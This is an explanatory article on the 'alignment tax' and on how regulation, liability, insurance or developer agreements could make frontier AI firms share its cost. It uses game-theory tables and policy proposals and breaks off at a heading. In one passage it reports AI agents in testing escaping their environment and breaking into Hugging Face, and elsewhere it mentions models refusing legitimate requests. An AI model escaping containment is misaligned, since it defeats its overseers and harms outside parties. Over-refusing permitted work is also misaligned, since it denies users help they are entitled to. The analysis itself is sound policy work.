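# Regulation, treaties and industry agreements as ways to sustain an alignment tax

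## What an alignment tax is and why developers might not pay it alone

An alignment tax is the extra money, computing power or time a developer spends, or the performance it gives up, to build an aligned AI system instead of a similar unaligned one. An aligned system reliably does what its developers and users intend. Some researchers call this a "safety tax", but neither term refers to a government tax.

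Competition makes an alignment tax harder to bear than an ordinary engineering expense, because a company that spends more or releases later for the sake of safety may lose customers and investors to a rival that skipped the work. If it loses enough of them, most people end up using the rival's system, and the careful company's efforts have improved safety very little. This worry motivates proposals to make all serious competitors bear the tax together, through national law, an international treaty or an agreement among the developers themselves.

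Developers also bear costs that may not make their systems any more aligned, such as audit fees, paperwork and features they withhold for fear of misuse. The broader term "safety cost" covers these too. A law can force a company to bear safety costs, but the company can produce an aligned system only if someone knows how to build one.

### Four forms of the cost

In the research literature, an alignment tax includes developer time, extra compute and lost performance as well as money, according to *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models.

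An alignment tax can take the form of money, compute, performance or time. A company spends money when it hires people to write and rank thousands of chatbot answers so that the model learns which ones to avoid. It uses twice the compute per reply when its chatbot drafts two answers to every question and sends only the better one. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car with a speed cap, which is safer but gets its passenger home later. A company loses time when it finishes a model in March and tests it until June before selling it.

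Lost performance can be converted into compute. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, proposed the method in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If the aligned model scores lower than the unaligned one on some task, one measures how much more compute it needs in use to climb back to the same score. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one carries a tax of 100%. A model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, and one attempt on the rest, makes 1.3 attempts on average and carries a tax of 30%. (Leike gives 40% for this case, which counts the first of the four attempts as extra.)

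The tax can also be negative. Leike reports that people testing OpenAI's early models preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to those of GPT-3, the raw model it came from, even when a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT was compared with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Alignment training had made the product better, though the comparison leaves out any content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests. The training still cost money, by Leike's rough guess 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, and took about nine months, which his team later cut to three. He did not expect such figures to hold for stronger models. He argued that the same techniques stop working once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, and that developers then need new ones.

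### Paying the tax and reducing it

In a talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference in April 2020, alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to pay it, meaning that companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. Individual developers can be persuaded to do this, and the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry, which lists the talk as its source, adds that groups can coordinate so that their members pay together. The other is to reduce the tax, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align, until developers adopt the aligned version without much persuasion.

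The Alignment Forum entry places the real alignment tax between two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to release the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

Much technical research aims to reduce the alignment tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for instance, describes adding synthetic documents to the data a model first learns from. The method needs no new algorithms or architectures and, by the researchers' own measurements, appears to reduce general capability only slightly. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques with these properties. Some safety work may even pay for itself. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the possibility of an "alignment subsidy", in which a developer that can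 show its system obeys the law may face less liability and sell more easily to cautious buyers. The paper also says that whether legal alignment lowers performance is still an open empirical question.

Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, suggests that developers could reserve expensive safety measures for the few dangerous actions an AI system takes. A measure that multiplies cost by 100, applied to one action in a thousand, raises the total by about 10%. The usual objection to expensive measures assumes instead that every action bears the same extra cost. The proposal works only if developers can identify the dangerous actions beforehand, and Gooen concedes that it would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks.

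Reducing the tax complements coordinating to pay it, because a small tax is easier to agree on than a large one and gives developers less incentive to skip it and proceed unsafely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the extreme example of a rule that allowed only AI of 2010 quality. Such a rule would avoid the dangers of stronger systems, but so many actors would gain from breaking it that it is not a serious proposal.

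### The tax as a rate

One can also express the tax as a rate, by dividing what a developer spends on safety by what it spends on capability. A company that spends $1 billion on making its models more capable and $100 million on making them safe pays 10%. Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) describes a curve, the safety tax function, that gives the rate needed for safety at each level of capability. If the curve never rises above 10%, a steady 10% is enough.

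The shape of the curve depends on the kind of problem. Engineers can solve some problems once and apply the solution cheaply from then on, as builders do with fire-resistant materials. Others, such as computer security, keep changing with the technology and need continuing work. Cotton-Barratt thinks a mixture is typical. He expects the necessary rate to start low while a technology is weak, reach a peak, and settle at a lower level once researchers know how to make it safe. The difficulty of getting everyone to pay then depends on the height of the peak, how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and where the rate settles, in his tentative order of importance. A peak of 0.1% should be fairly easy to manage. If safety needed a thousand times the spending on capability, he writes, the world would need "some very serious coordination".

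In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), he guesses that the peak for AI will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning. One reason is that AI may by then do much of the work of improving AI, and capability research may be easier to automate than safety research because its progress is easier to score. He says he is not very confident in this. If he is right, developers' willingness to accept a rule at today's rate is little evidence that they would accept the rate at the peak.

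Leike's percentage and Cotton-Barratt's rate measure different things, and one can be high while the other is low. In Leike's example, AI systems do the alignment work for the next model, and without any tax this work would cost 1% of the model's development budget. A 1,000% tax on those systems would raise the cost to 11% of the budget, which a company might well accept. But a customer who had to pay eleven times the price for every answer would go elsewhere.

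### Two developers and one choice

Companies in most industries have reason to make safe products because buyers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that these pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and in 2019 there was little regulation aimed at AI. They suggest that drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety because liability and regulation have raised the minimum standard. Where these pressures are weak and being first is valuable, each company gains by cutting safety work to move faster, which gives its rivals reason to do the same.

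Leike gives image generators as a possible example. OpenAI released DALL·E 2 with more conservative restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted. He notes that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. He thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers.

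In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pay the alignment tax. Each cell shows how well A does, then how well B does, in arbitrary units.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A does not pay** | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B pays, A gets 8 by paying and 10 by not paying. If B does not pay, A gets 2 by paying and 5 by not paying. A therefore does better not to pay whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So neither pays and each gets 5, although each would get 8 if both paid. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

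Trust does not solve this problem, because A does better by not paying even if it is certain that B will pay. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will pay. A's expected payoff is 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 6*p* if it pays and 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 5*p* if it does not. Paying would be better only if *p* were greater than 3, which is impossible for a probability, so the outcome will change only if someone changes the payoffs.

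### Law, treaty and agreement

Three instruments could sustain an alignment tax. Under a national law, a government requires every developer in its jurisdiction to take certain safety measures and punishes those that do not. Under an international agreement, states promise one another to hold their own developers, and themselves, to common limits. Under an industry agreement, developers make promises directly to one another and rely on contracts, outside inspectors or their reputations to enforce them.

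Regulation, treaties and industry agreements can each fail because a competitor stays outside them. A state can refuse to sign a treaty, and a company can decline to join an industry agreement. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. A company cannot opt out of its own country's law, but it can move to another country. Askell and colleagues thought that AI companies could generally relocate easily, so national rules might lead governments to compete for them.

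A competitor can also join an agreement and then not comply with it. It might train a model in secret, falsify test results or read a vague clause in its own favour. Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two dangers for treaties in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic. A party may violate the treaty secretly, or withdraw openly once it finds that convenient.

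Finally, AI development or use can move to places, companies or models that the rule does not cover, even if every member complies. This is called leakage, a term from work on trade and the environment. *The theory of international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 2005) treats it as a separate problem. When some countries limit pollution, polluting production can shift to countries that do not. In AI, customers might switch to a foreign supplier or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Leakage differs from simple non-participation because the rule itself causes the shift, by making the covered products more expensive, slower or less useful.

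### Adding a fine

Now suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 5 on any developer it catches not paying the tax. A developer multiplies the fine by its chance of being caught, so the expected fine is 4 if that chance is 80% and 2 if it is 40%. The table gives A's expected result in each case.

| | B pays: A pays | B pays: A does not | B does not: A pays | B does not: A does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
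| No fine | 8 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Fine of 5, 80% detection | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine of 5, 40% detection | 8 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

With 80% detection, A does better to pay the tax whatever B does. A gets 8 instead of 6 if B pays, and 2 instead of 1 if B does not. The same holds for B, so both pay and both get 8. Neither needs to trust the other, and neither is fined.

With 40% detection this no longer holds. If B pays, A gets 8 whether or not it pays, so it has no reason to prefer paying. If B does not pay, A gets 3 by not paying and 2 by paying. The size of the fine is the same, but the developers can return to the outcome in which neither pays, now with the added risk of being fined.

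For paying to be the better choice whatever the other developer does, the expected fine has to exceed 3, the larger of the two gains from not paying. With a fine of 5, the chance of detection must be above 60%; with a 40% chance of detection, the fine must exceed 7.5. If the fine is 5 and the chance of detection is between 40% and 60%, each developer wants to do whatever the other does. At 50%, if B pays, A gets 8 by paying and 7.5 by not paying; if B does not pay, A gets 2 by paying and 2.5 by not paying. A's choice in this range depends on how much it trusts B, and it needs more trust when detection is weaker. At 50% detection, A should pay if it thinks B is more likely than not to pay; at 45%, it should pay only if it puts the chance above 75%. A conditional commitment, a promise to pay only if a named rival pays too, could lead both to pay in this range. It could not do so in the original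 game, where A would gain by breaking the promise.

All of this assumes that the rule binds both developers. Suppose instead that B is outside the regulator's jurisdiction and doesn't pay the tax, while A still faces an 80% chance of detection. A gets 2 if it pays and 1 if it doesn't, so it pays. A's compliance gives B the market, and B gets 10, whereas each developer got 5 before the rule.

### What the example leaves out

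The most important assumption is that a developer gains by being the only one not to pay. Carlsmith doubts that this holds when the danger is catastrophe. In his illustration, a country that rushes to build superintelligent AI runs a 50% risk of human extinction, but the risk is 10% if neither it nor its rival rushes. If its rival is holding back, a country would add 40 percentage points of risk by rushing alone, and may well decide against it. In the numbers above, this lowers the 10 to below 8. Each side then wants to pay if the other does, which game theorists call a stag hunt, and an agreement mostly has to reassure each side that the other will pay. Carlsmith adds that an actor who does not believe in the danger will rush regardless. Formal race models, such as the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), show how such payoffs change behaviour.

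The advantage of being first may also be smaller than the example implies. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find this worth more than an early start. They also note that real developers compete repeatedly, so a company that cheats this year can expect its rivals to retaliate next year. This makes cooperation easier than in a single round. Some of the people who run and staff these companies also care about safety for its own sake, and the example's numbers leave this out.

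Other omitted factors make the problem harder. Real developers choose how much to spend on safety, and one may spend too little because it misjudged the risk. If an agreement is unclear, honest parties can disagree about whether anyone has broken it. A fine may come long after the offender has taken the lead, or be more than the offender can pay.

The table leaves out effects on the public. The developers' 8 and 5 don't include the harm an unsafe system might do to other people, and an agreement could raise both companies' results by raising prices, which competition law exists to prevent.

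The example also leaves out a developer that is already well ahead. Such a company can slow down and spend the time on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". This requires no law, treaty or promise from a rival, but it lasts only as long as the lead, which may be short when every competitor is racing.

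## The case for national law that binds every frontier developer

A promise binds only the company that makes it, and the companies that care least about safety are the least likely to make one. But a government can change a company's incentives without its consent. Supporters therefore want a national law covering every frontier developer, meaning every company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

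Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues for a national law that would bind every frontier developer, including his own company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) first defends leading by voluntary example. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. But he also writes that "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

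According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants binding laws because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public. This differs from the worry about losing customers to a careless rival. Suppose four of five developers pay the alignment tax and the fifth releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Even if the other four kept all their customers, their spending did not prevent this. For such dangers, the least careful developer matters most, and it is also the one a voluntary scheme is most likely to miss.

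The idea of licensing is older than these essays. In 2023 Markus Anderljung and co-authors argued that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection against the most capable models, and they discussed licensing alongside safety standards and reporting duties. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, later drafted a model bill with civil and criminal liability and emergency powers, but it never became law. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* quotes the group's director as saying that private AI companies "lack the right incentives" to address the risk fully.

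Anthropic was slower to support binding rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company had supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, but feared that stricter rules, written before anyone knew what form the dangers would take, would add paperwork and miss the real risks. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, convinced him that frontier models posed real cybersecurity risks. He now wants an AI equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests and certifies aircraft in the United States.

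### A licence step by step

Strict licensing forbids a company to train or release a covered model without prior approval. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* proposed a looser system, in which developers test and report and an agency may then block a release. In Part 2, Amodei goes further and proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier".

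Lawmakers first have to decide whom the rules cover. Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A university that crossed this compute threshold would be exempt unless it also met one of the financial tests.

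*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column in Hot Air, objects that sample legislation from Anthropic also sets its compute threshold at 10^25, although today's frontier models use about 10^27. California and New York set theirs at 10^26. The financial tests in the June framework would exempt small companies, but a large company could still face the full rules for a model far behind the frontier. But a dangerous model may eventually fall below a high threshold, because developers are learning to train capable models with less compute. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may have to replace the compute threshold.

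A covered developer would assess its own models. The June framework names four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and another document whenever they released a model that was materially more capable or had materially weaker safeguards. They could redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but a reader of the public version should still be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk.

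Under Part 2, a developer would assess alignment, monitoring and security earlier, whenever it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. The reason, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, is that an internal model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as a released one. The timing also matters for competition, because a developer that had to account for its model only at release could already have used it for months to build the next one.

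Self-assessment is easy to game, and Mowshowitz doubts that any reporting rule could stop a determined company from complying only on paper. He accuses Anthropic of writing one document to comply with California's law and using another for its real decisions. Both proposals therefore add outside testing. The June framework would require each developer to engage an independent evaluator within six months of enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the developer's most capable models and publish any disagreement with the report's conclusions. Part 2 would have government agencies or government-licensed private organisations do the testing.

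Amodei also wants every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. He bases the idea on bank supervision, in which examiners work on site. Evaluators on site can check whether staff follow the company's written procedures, instead of relying only on the documents it chooses to send.

If developers choose and pay their evaluators, they will tend to pick lenient ones. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a common industry fund could pay them. Hot Air's columnist claims there is a different conflict of interest, that Anthropic and its associates built or funded most of the organisations able to do the work. The column offers little evidence for its broader insinuations, but the pool of qualified people is small, and Anthropic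 concedes that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a bill in Congress called the FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, to report every year on whether the auditors remain independent.

Next comes approval or refusal. Anthropic's framework offers lawmakers a menu of options, one of which would let an agency act on four grounds:

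- the developer has not completed or published the required reports;
- its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the assessment or evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court for each remedy, or bar it from acting on its own estimate of the risk.

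The June framework covers only deployment. Part 2 would also let the government stop training and internal use, and Parekh calls the combination of testing and pacing rules "something close to a license to train". Unlike under a strict licence, though, a company could go ahead unless the agency stopped it. A slow agency could therefore leave an unsafe model on the market, whereas under a strict licence its delays would keep a safe model off.

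Either system needs a standard for refusing a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 comment on an OpenAI blueprint that also asks for severe-risk evaluations, notes that the duties in such lists must come in order and have prerequisites the lists don't state. For instance, an agency cannot fairly refuse one model and pass another until it can measure both in the same way. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says the ideal rule would be a maximum level of risk, such as less than a 1% existential risk per month, enforced by outside assessors. It concedes that this would take longer to prepare and might be difficult to carry out competently. Nobody has enough experience of such disasters to check whether an assessor's 1% estimate was right.

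The developer's duties would continue after approval. Anthropic's framework would require a company to certify each year that it had followed its own safety framework, and to report critical incidents within 15 days. The FRONTIER Act would require reports within 72 hours. Under three of its four categories of reportable incident, a developer would have to report an event such as unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) even if no harm resulted. Employees could report violations without retaliation, which would give the regulator a source of information the company does not control.

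Finally, Anthropic proposes civil penalties for failing to test, publish or report, which would rise with repeated violations and with global revenue. A fixed fine of $10 million would mean little to a company with revenue of $50 billion, whereas a fine of 4% of revenue would be $2 billion. The framework sets no percentage, and the right one in the two-developer example depends on the chance of detection. Blocking a release would remove the gain from skipping the alignment tax, but only if the agency finds out in time.

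### A waiting period and capability thresholds

Amodei's other two principles regulate the speed of development. The speed limit applies to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. The law would set a waiting period, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The developer could still use the model for safety work, and a qualified agency could lengthen the period.

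If a company finished training a model on 1 January, a 90-day rule would have its researchers keep using the previous model to design the next one until early April, while safety researchers studied the new one. The company would lose the extra progress the new model would have made possible in those three months. That loss is small if AI only helps with some of the coding and large if it does most of the research, so the alignment tax from the same 90-day rule would grow as automation advanced.

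Amodei wants a law here because the leads between companies are short. He estimates that American laboratories are usually only a few months apart, and sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose much of its lead over its domestic rivals, whereas a rule for all of them would leave their order roughly unchanged. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

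The fifth principle, pacing, means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In September Amodei suggested either limiting the compute that companies use for capability research or blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety and security. He now prefers blocking. A threshold lets a company move sooner if it solves its safety problems sooner, while a compute cap slows careful and careless companies equally. Parekh notes that Amodei would allow the agency to block a model that posed no imminent risk.

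Part 2 gives no values for the thresholds, and the size of the tax depends on them. If an agency demanded proof of alignment that no one yet knew how to produce, the rule would amount to an indefinite pause, which Amodei calls "both infeasible and undesirable". If the agency accepted whatever the companies could already do, the rule would require little extra work from them and add little safety.

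### Liability and insurance

A second legal route leaves developers free to train and release models but makes them pay for the harm those models cause. Under ordinary negligence law, victims can sue for damages if they can show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Amodei wants to keep this alongside regulation, so that complying with the new rules would not by itself protect a company from lawsuits. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make such suits against AI developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

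Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. For example, a developer with $50 billion in assets might have a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. A safety measure that costs $0.8 billion a year and halves the risk would spare the public $1 billion a year in expected damage but save the developer only $0.25 billion. If the developer considers only its own finances, it will not buy the measure.

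Mandatory insurance is one remedy. If X cannot legally operate without insurance for the full $200 billion, a fair premium is about $2 billion a year, or $1 billion if X adopts the measure. X then saves $1 billion in premiums by spending $0.8 billion on the measure. The insurer also has reason to inspect X, because the insurer's own money is at stake.

This depends on an insurer that can judge the risk and afford the payout. Insurers usually set prices from past accidents, but there have been no AI catastrophes, and few insurers could pay $200 billion. A lower requirement, such as $20 billion, would be easier to meet but would not solve the problem, because X could already pay for a loss of that size itself.

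Shared residual liability instead makes the other frontier developers pay whatever part of the damage remains unpaid. If X's accident cost $200 billion and X paid $50 billion, its rivals would together owe the remaining $150 billion. Their expected cost is $1.5 billion a year, and X's safety measure would cut it by $0.75 billion. Adding X's own saving of $0.25 billion brings the total to $1 billion, which exceeds the measure's price. The rivals would therefore have reason to press X to adopt the measure, help pay for it, or report X to the regulator, and they would know better than most insurers what to look for.

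But with four equal rivals, each would save less than $0.2 billion a year, so each might leave the monitoring to the others. A careful company would also pay for a reckless one unless the law set contributions by risk. And if an accident cost more than the whole industry could pay, the same gap would reappear on a larger scale.

American nuclear power is a partial precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys private insurance, and if the damage from an accident exceeds that cover, all operators contribute to a common pool, up to a fixed limit per reactor. The operators also inspect one another's plants through an institute they founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The pool is probably not the only reason for these inspections, since operators also feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against the whole industry.

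The two routes ask a competitor to pay different things at different times.

| Route | What a competitor pays | When |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing or blocking power | Tests, evaluators, delay and sometimes a model it may not use or sell | Before training, internal use or release |
| Ordinary liability | Damages, up to what it owns | After harm and a successful lawsuit |
| Mandatory insurance | A premium, lower for safer companies if insurers can tell them apart | Before operating, and every year after |
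| Shared residual liability | Part of the damages a rival cannot pay, plus the cost of watching that rival | Watching beforehand, damages after the accident |

Liability law is best suited to harms that are limited, traceable and likely to reach a court. It is weakest against the extreme dangers that motivate most proposals for an alignment tax, because nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability is vital but not enough on its own. Licensing applies before harm occurs, but it relies on officials to recognise a dangerous model in advance.

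### Whether such a law can pass

American developers could challenge a licensing law in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines claims based on free speech (First Amendment), limits on agency power (administrative law), and due process and equal protection (Fourteenth Amendment). It concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers draft it carefully.

Political resistance has so far mattered more. Legislation in the United States has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), though Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. The company's record on state laws has also drawn criticism. Part 2 calls for a federal minimum that states could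 exceed, but according to Diario TI, TechCrunch described an Anthropic draft bill that would have overridden state laws. The draft became known in October.

Other lawmakers want a stricter law. Maura Barrett reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Casar argues against Amodei that slowing the development of uncontrollable systems does not prevent anyone from building them. Either law would need Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto, and Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

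## The case for agreement among developers

An agreement among developers doesn't need a vote in Congress or a president's signature, and only a few companies would have to join it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress and that the others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, a deal between those two would cover most of the frontier for now. But Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also train advanced models, and any of them might take the lead if the top two slowed down. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would be writing everyone's rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

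Developers also see new capabilities before anyone else. While Claude Mythos was still unreleased, Anthropic knew that it could exploit old, undetected flaws in widely used software. But developers do not always know what their models are doing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests.

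The strongest argument is that developers may be able to act faster than governments. On 3 September, five state legislators who led work on frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties would verify. The legislators wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want the framework to replace legislation (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Their call carries some weight because their usual approach is to legislate.

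Dario Amodei similarly argues that companies should set standards together while lawmakers work, because laws take time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes this passage from his September essay. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company did not need to wait for a law before addressing safety. This was a change of emphasis from June, when, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, OpenAI argued that governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must determine the rules.

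### How a conditional commitment works

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", acknowledging that no laboratory is in a position to slow down alone. One answer is for a developer to commit to accepting the alignment tax on condition that its rivals do too. Anthropic came close to such a promise in June. According to Lawfare, the company said it expected to slow or temporarily pause if reliable verification existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

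In the two-developer example, A and B each get a payoff of 8 if both accept the alignment tax and 5 if neither does. If only one accepts it, that developer gets 2 and the other gets 10. The table shows B's payoff under three promises by A.

| A's promise | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| To pay whatever B does | 8 | 10 |
| To pay only while B pays, when A can see B's choice | 8 | 5 |
| To pay only while B pays, when A cannot see B's choice | 8 | 10, if A believes B is paying |

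If A promises unconditionally to pay the alignment tax, B can get 10 by not paying it. If A instead promises to pay only as long as B does, and can see what B does, B can no longer get 10 and does better to pay. If A cannot see B's choice, B can claim to be paying when it is not, and get 10 while A gets 2. A can foresee this, so it does not pay either, and both get 5.

B must also be able to see what A does. Once B is keeping its promise, A could get 10 by breaking its own, and A has reason to keep it only if B would notice and stop. Both developers must therefore keep their promises over time, for instance by testing each new model for three months, so that each can always stop if the other does.

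A workable commitment first needs a trigger. If A will accept the alignment tax once B does, and B will accept it once A does, both can keep their word by doing nothing. With a date or a test result as the trigger, both can start at the same moment. Companies must also be clear about what they would accept. Amodei opposes an indefinite pause, but Mowshowitz asks him whether he would oppose one that included all relevant parties. Without an answer, rivals cannot tell whether he objects to pausing at all or only to pausing while others continue.

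The commitment should also name the rivals it depends on. If A's promise depends on every developer in the world, a single refusal releases A from it. If it depends only on B, a third developer may win customers from both while they bear the alignment tax. Anthropic's phrase "at or near the frontier" leaves unclear whether a Chinese laboratory six months behind would count.

A company then needs to see what its rivals are doing early enough to respond. Suppose the payoffs in the example build up evenly over a year, B cheats from the first day, and A stops paying the tax as soon as it notices. If A notices after three months, B averages 6.25 over the year, less than the 8 it would have got by paying the tax. If A takes nine months, B averages 8.75. B gains by cheating only if A takes more than about seven months to notice. In practice A may have less time, because a company that gains a lead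 by cheating could keep it after its rivals find out. Amodei's embedded evaluators are supposed to supply this information, but Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Finally, the parties need an exit rule. Without one, a company that suspects a rival of cheating must either keep complying or break its word. A fixed end date is a poor rule. If an agreement ends on 31 December, B can cheat in December, when A has no time to respond. A may therefore stop complying in November, which gives B reason to cheat in October. The companies can avoid a known last day by ending the agreement when a condition is met, such as every party's models passing a safety test.

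The threat to leave must also be believable. A company that has dismissed its training staff and rented out its chips cannot restart quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of two countries. Restraint lasts only if each country can credibly threaten to restart, if monitoring is strong enough to deter cheating but cheap enough that both still gain, and if catching up takes long enough for the other side to react. The time to react shrinks even when both countries comply, because their computing power keeps growing and a secret restart would advance faster.

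Companies might also hold back without a formal promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose capabilities can exceed a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. The firm in front races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. The firm behind always races. If the firms are level, both pause when they are not too far above the threshold and race when they are well above it. If real firms behave like this, restraint will be easier to sustain when it starts early.

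### Pausing together or stepping aside

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, an outside team called ARC Evals tested it and concluded that the version it examined did not have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that whenever one developer discovers such capabilities through testing, all frontier developers pause certain research and development activities until they have analysed and dealt with the danger.

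A company loses less by testing its models honestly if its competitors will pause whenever it has to. Suppose company A finds that its new model can help design a pathogen. If A has to pause alone, it loses ground to its competitors B and C, so it has a reason not to test thoroughly. If B and C pause too, A keeps its position. But B and C then have to pause over a problem they did not find, and they may suspect A of exaggerating it to hold them back. They would need to see the test results or trust whoever ran the test.

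OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but the charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

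In the two-developer example, this would take B out of the race, so A could accept the alignment tax without losing customers to B. The move would be fairly easy to see, since B's engineers would start helping A, but it is much harder to tell whether the trigger has occurred. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success, and a company near the frontier can usually claim to be just as close. The charter also doesn't require anything from the rival in return, so a competitor gains nothing by making the same promise.

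### Common limits on capability

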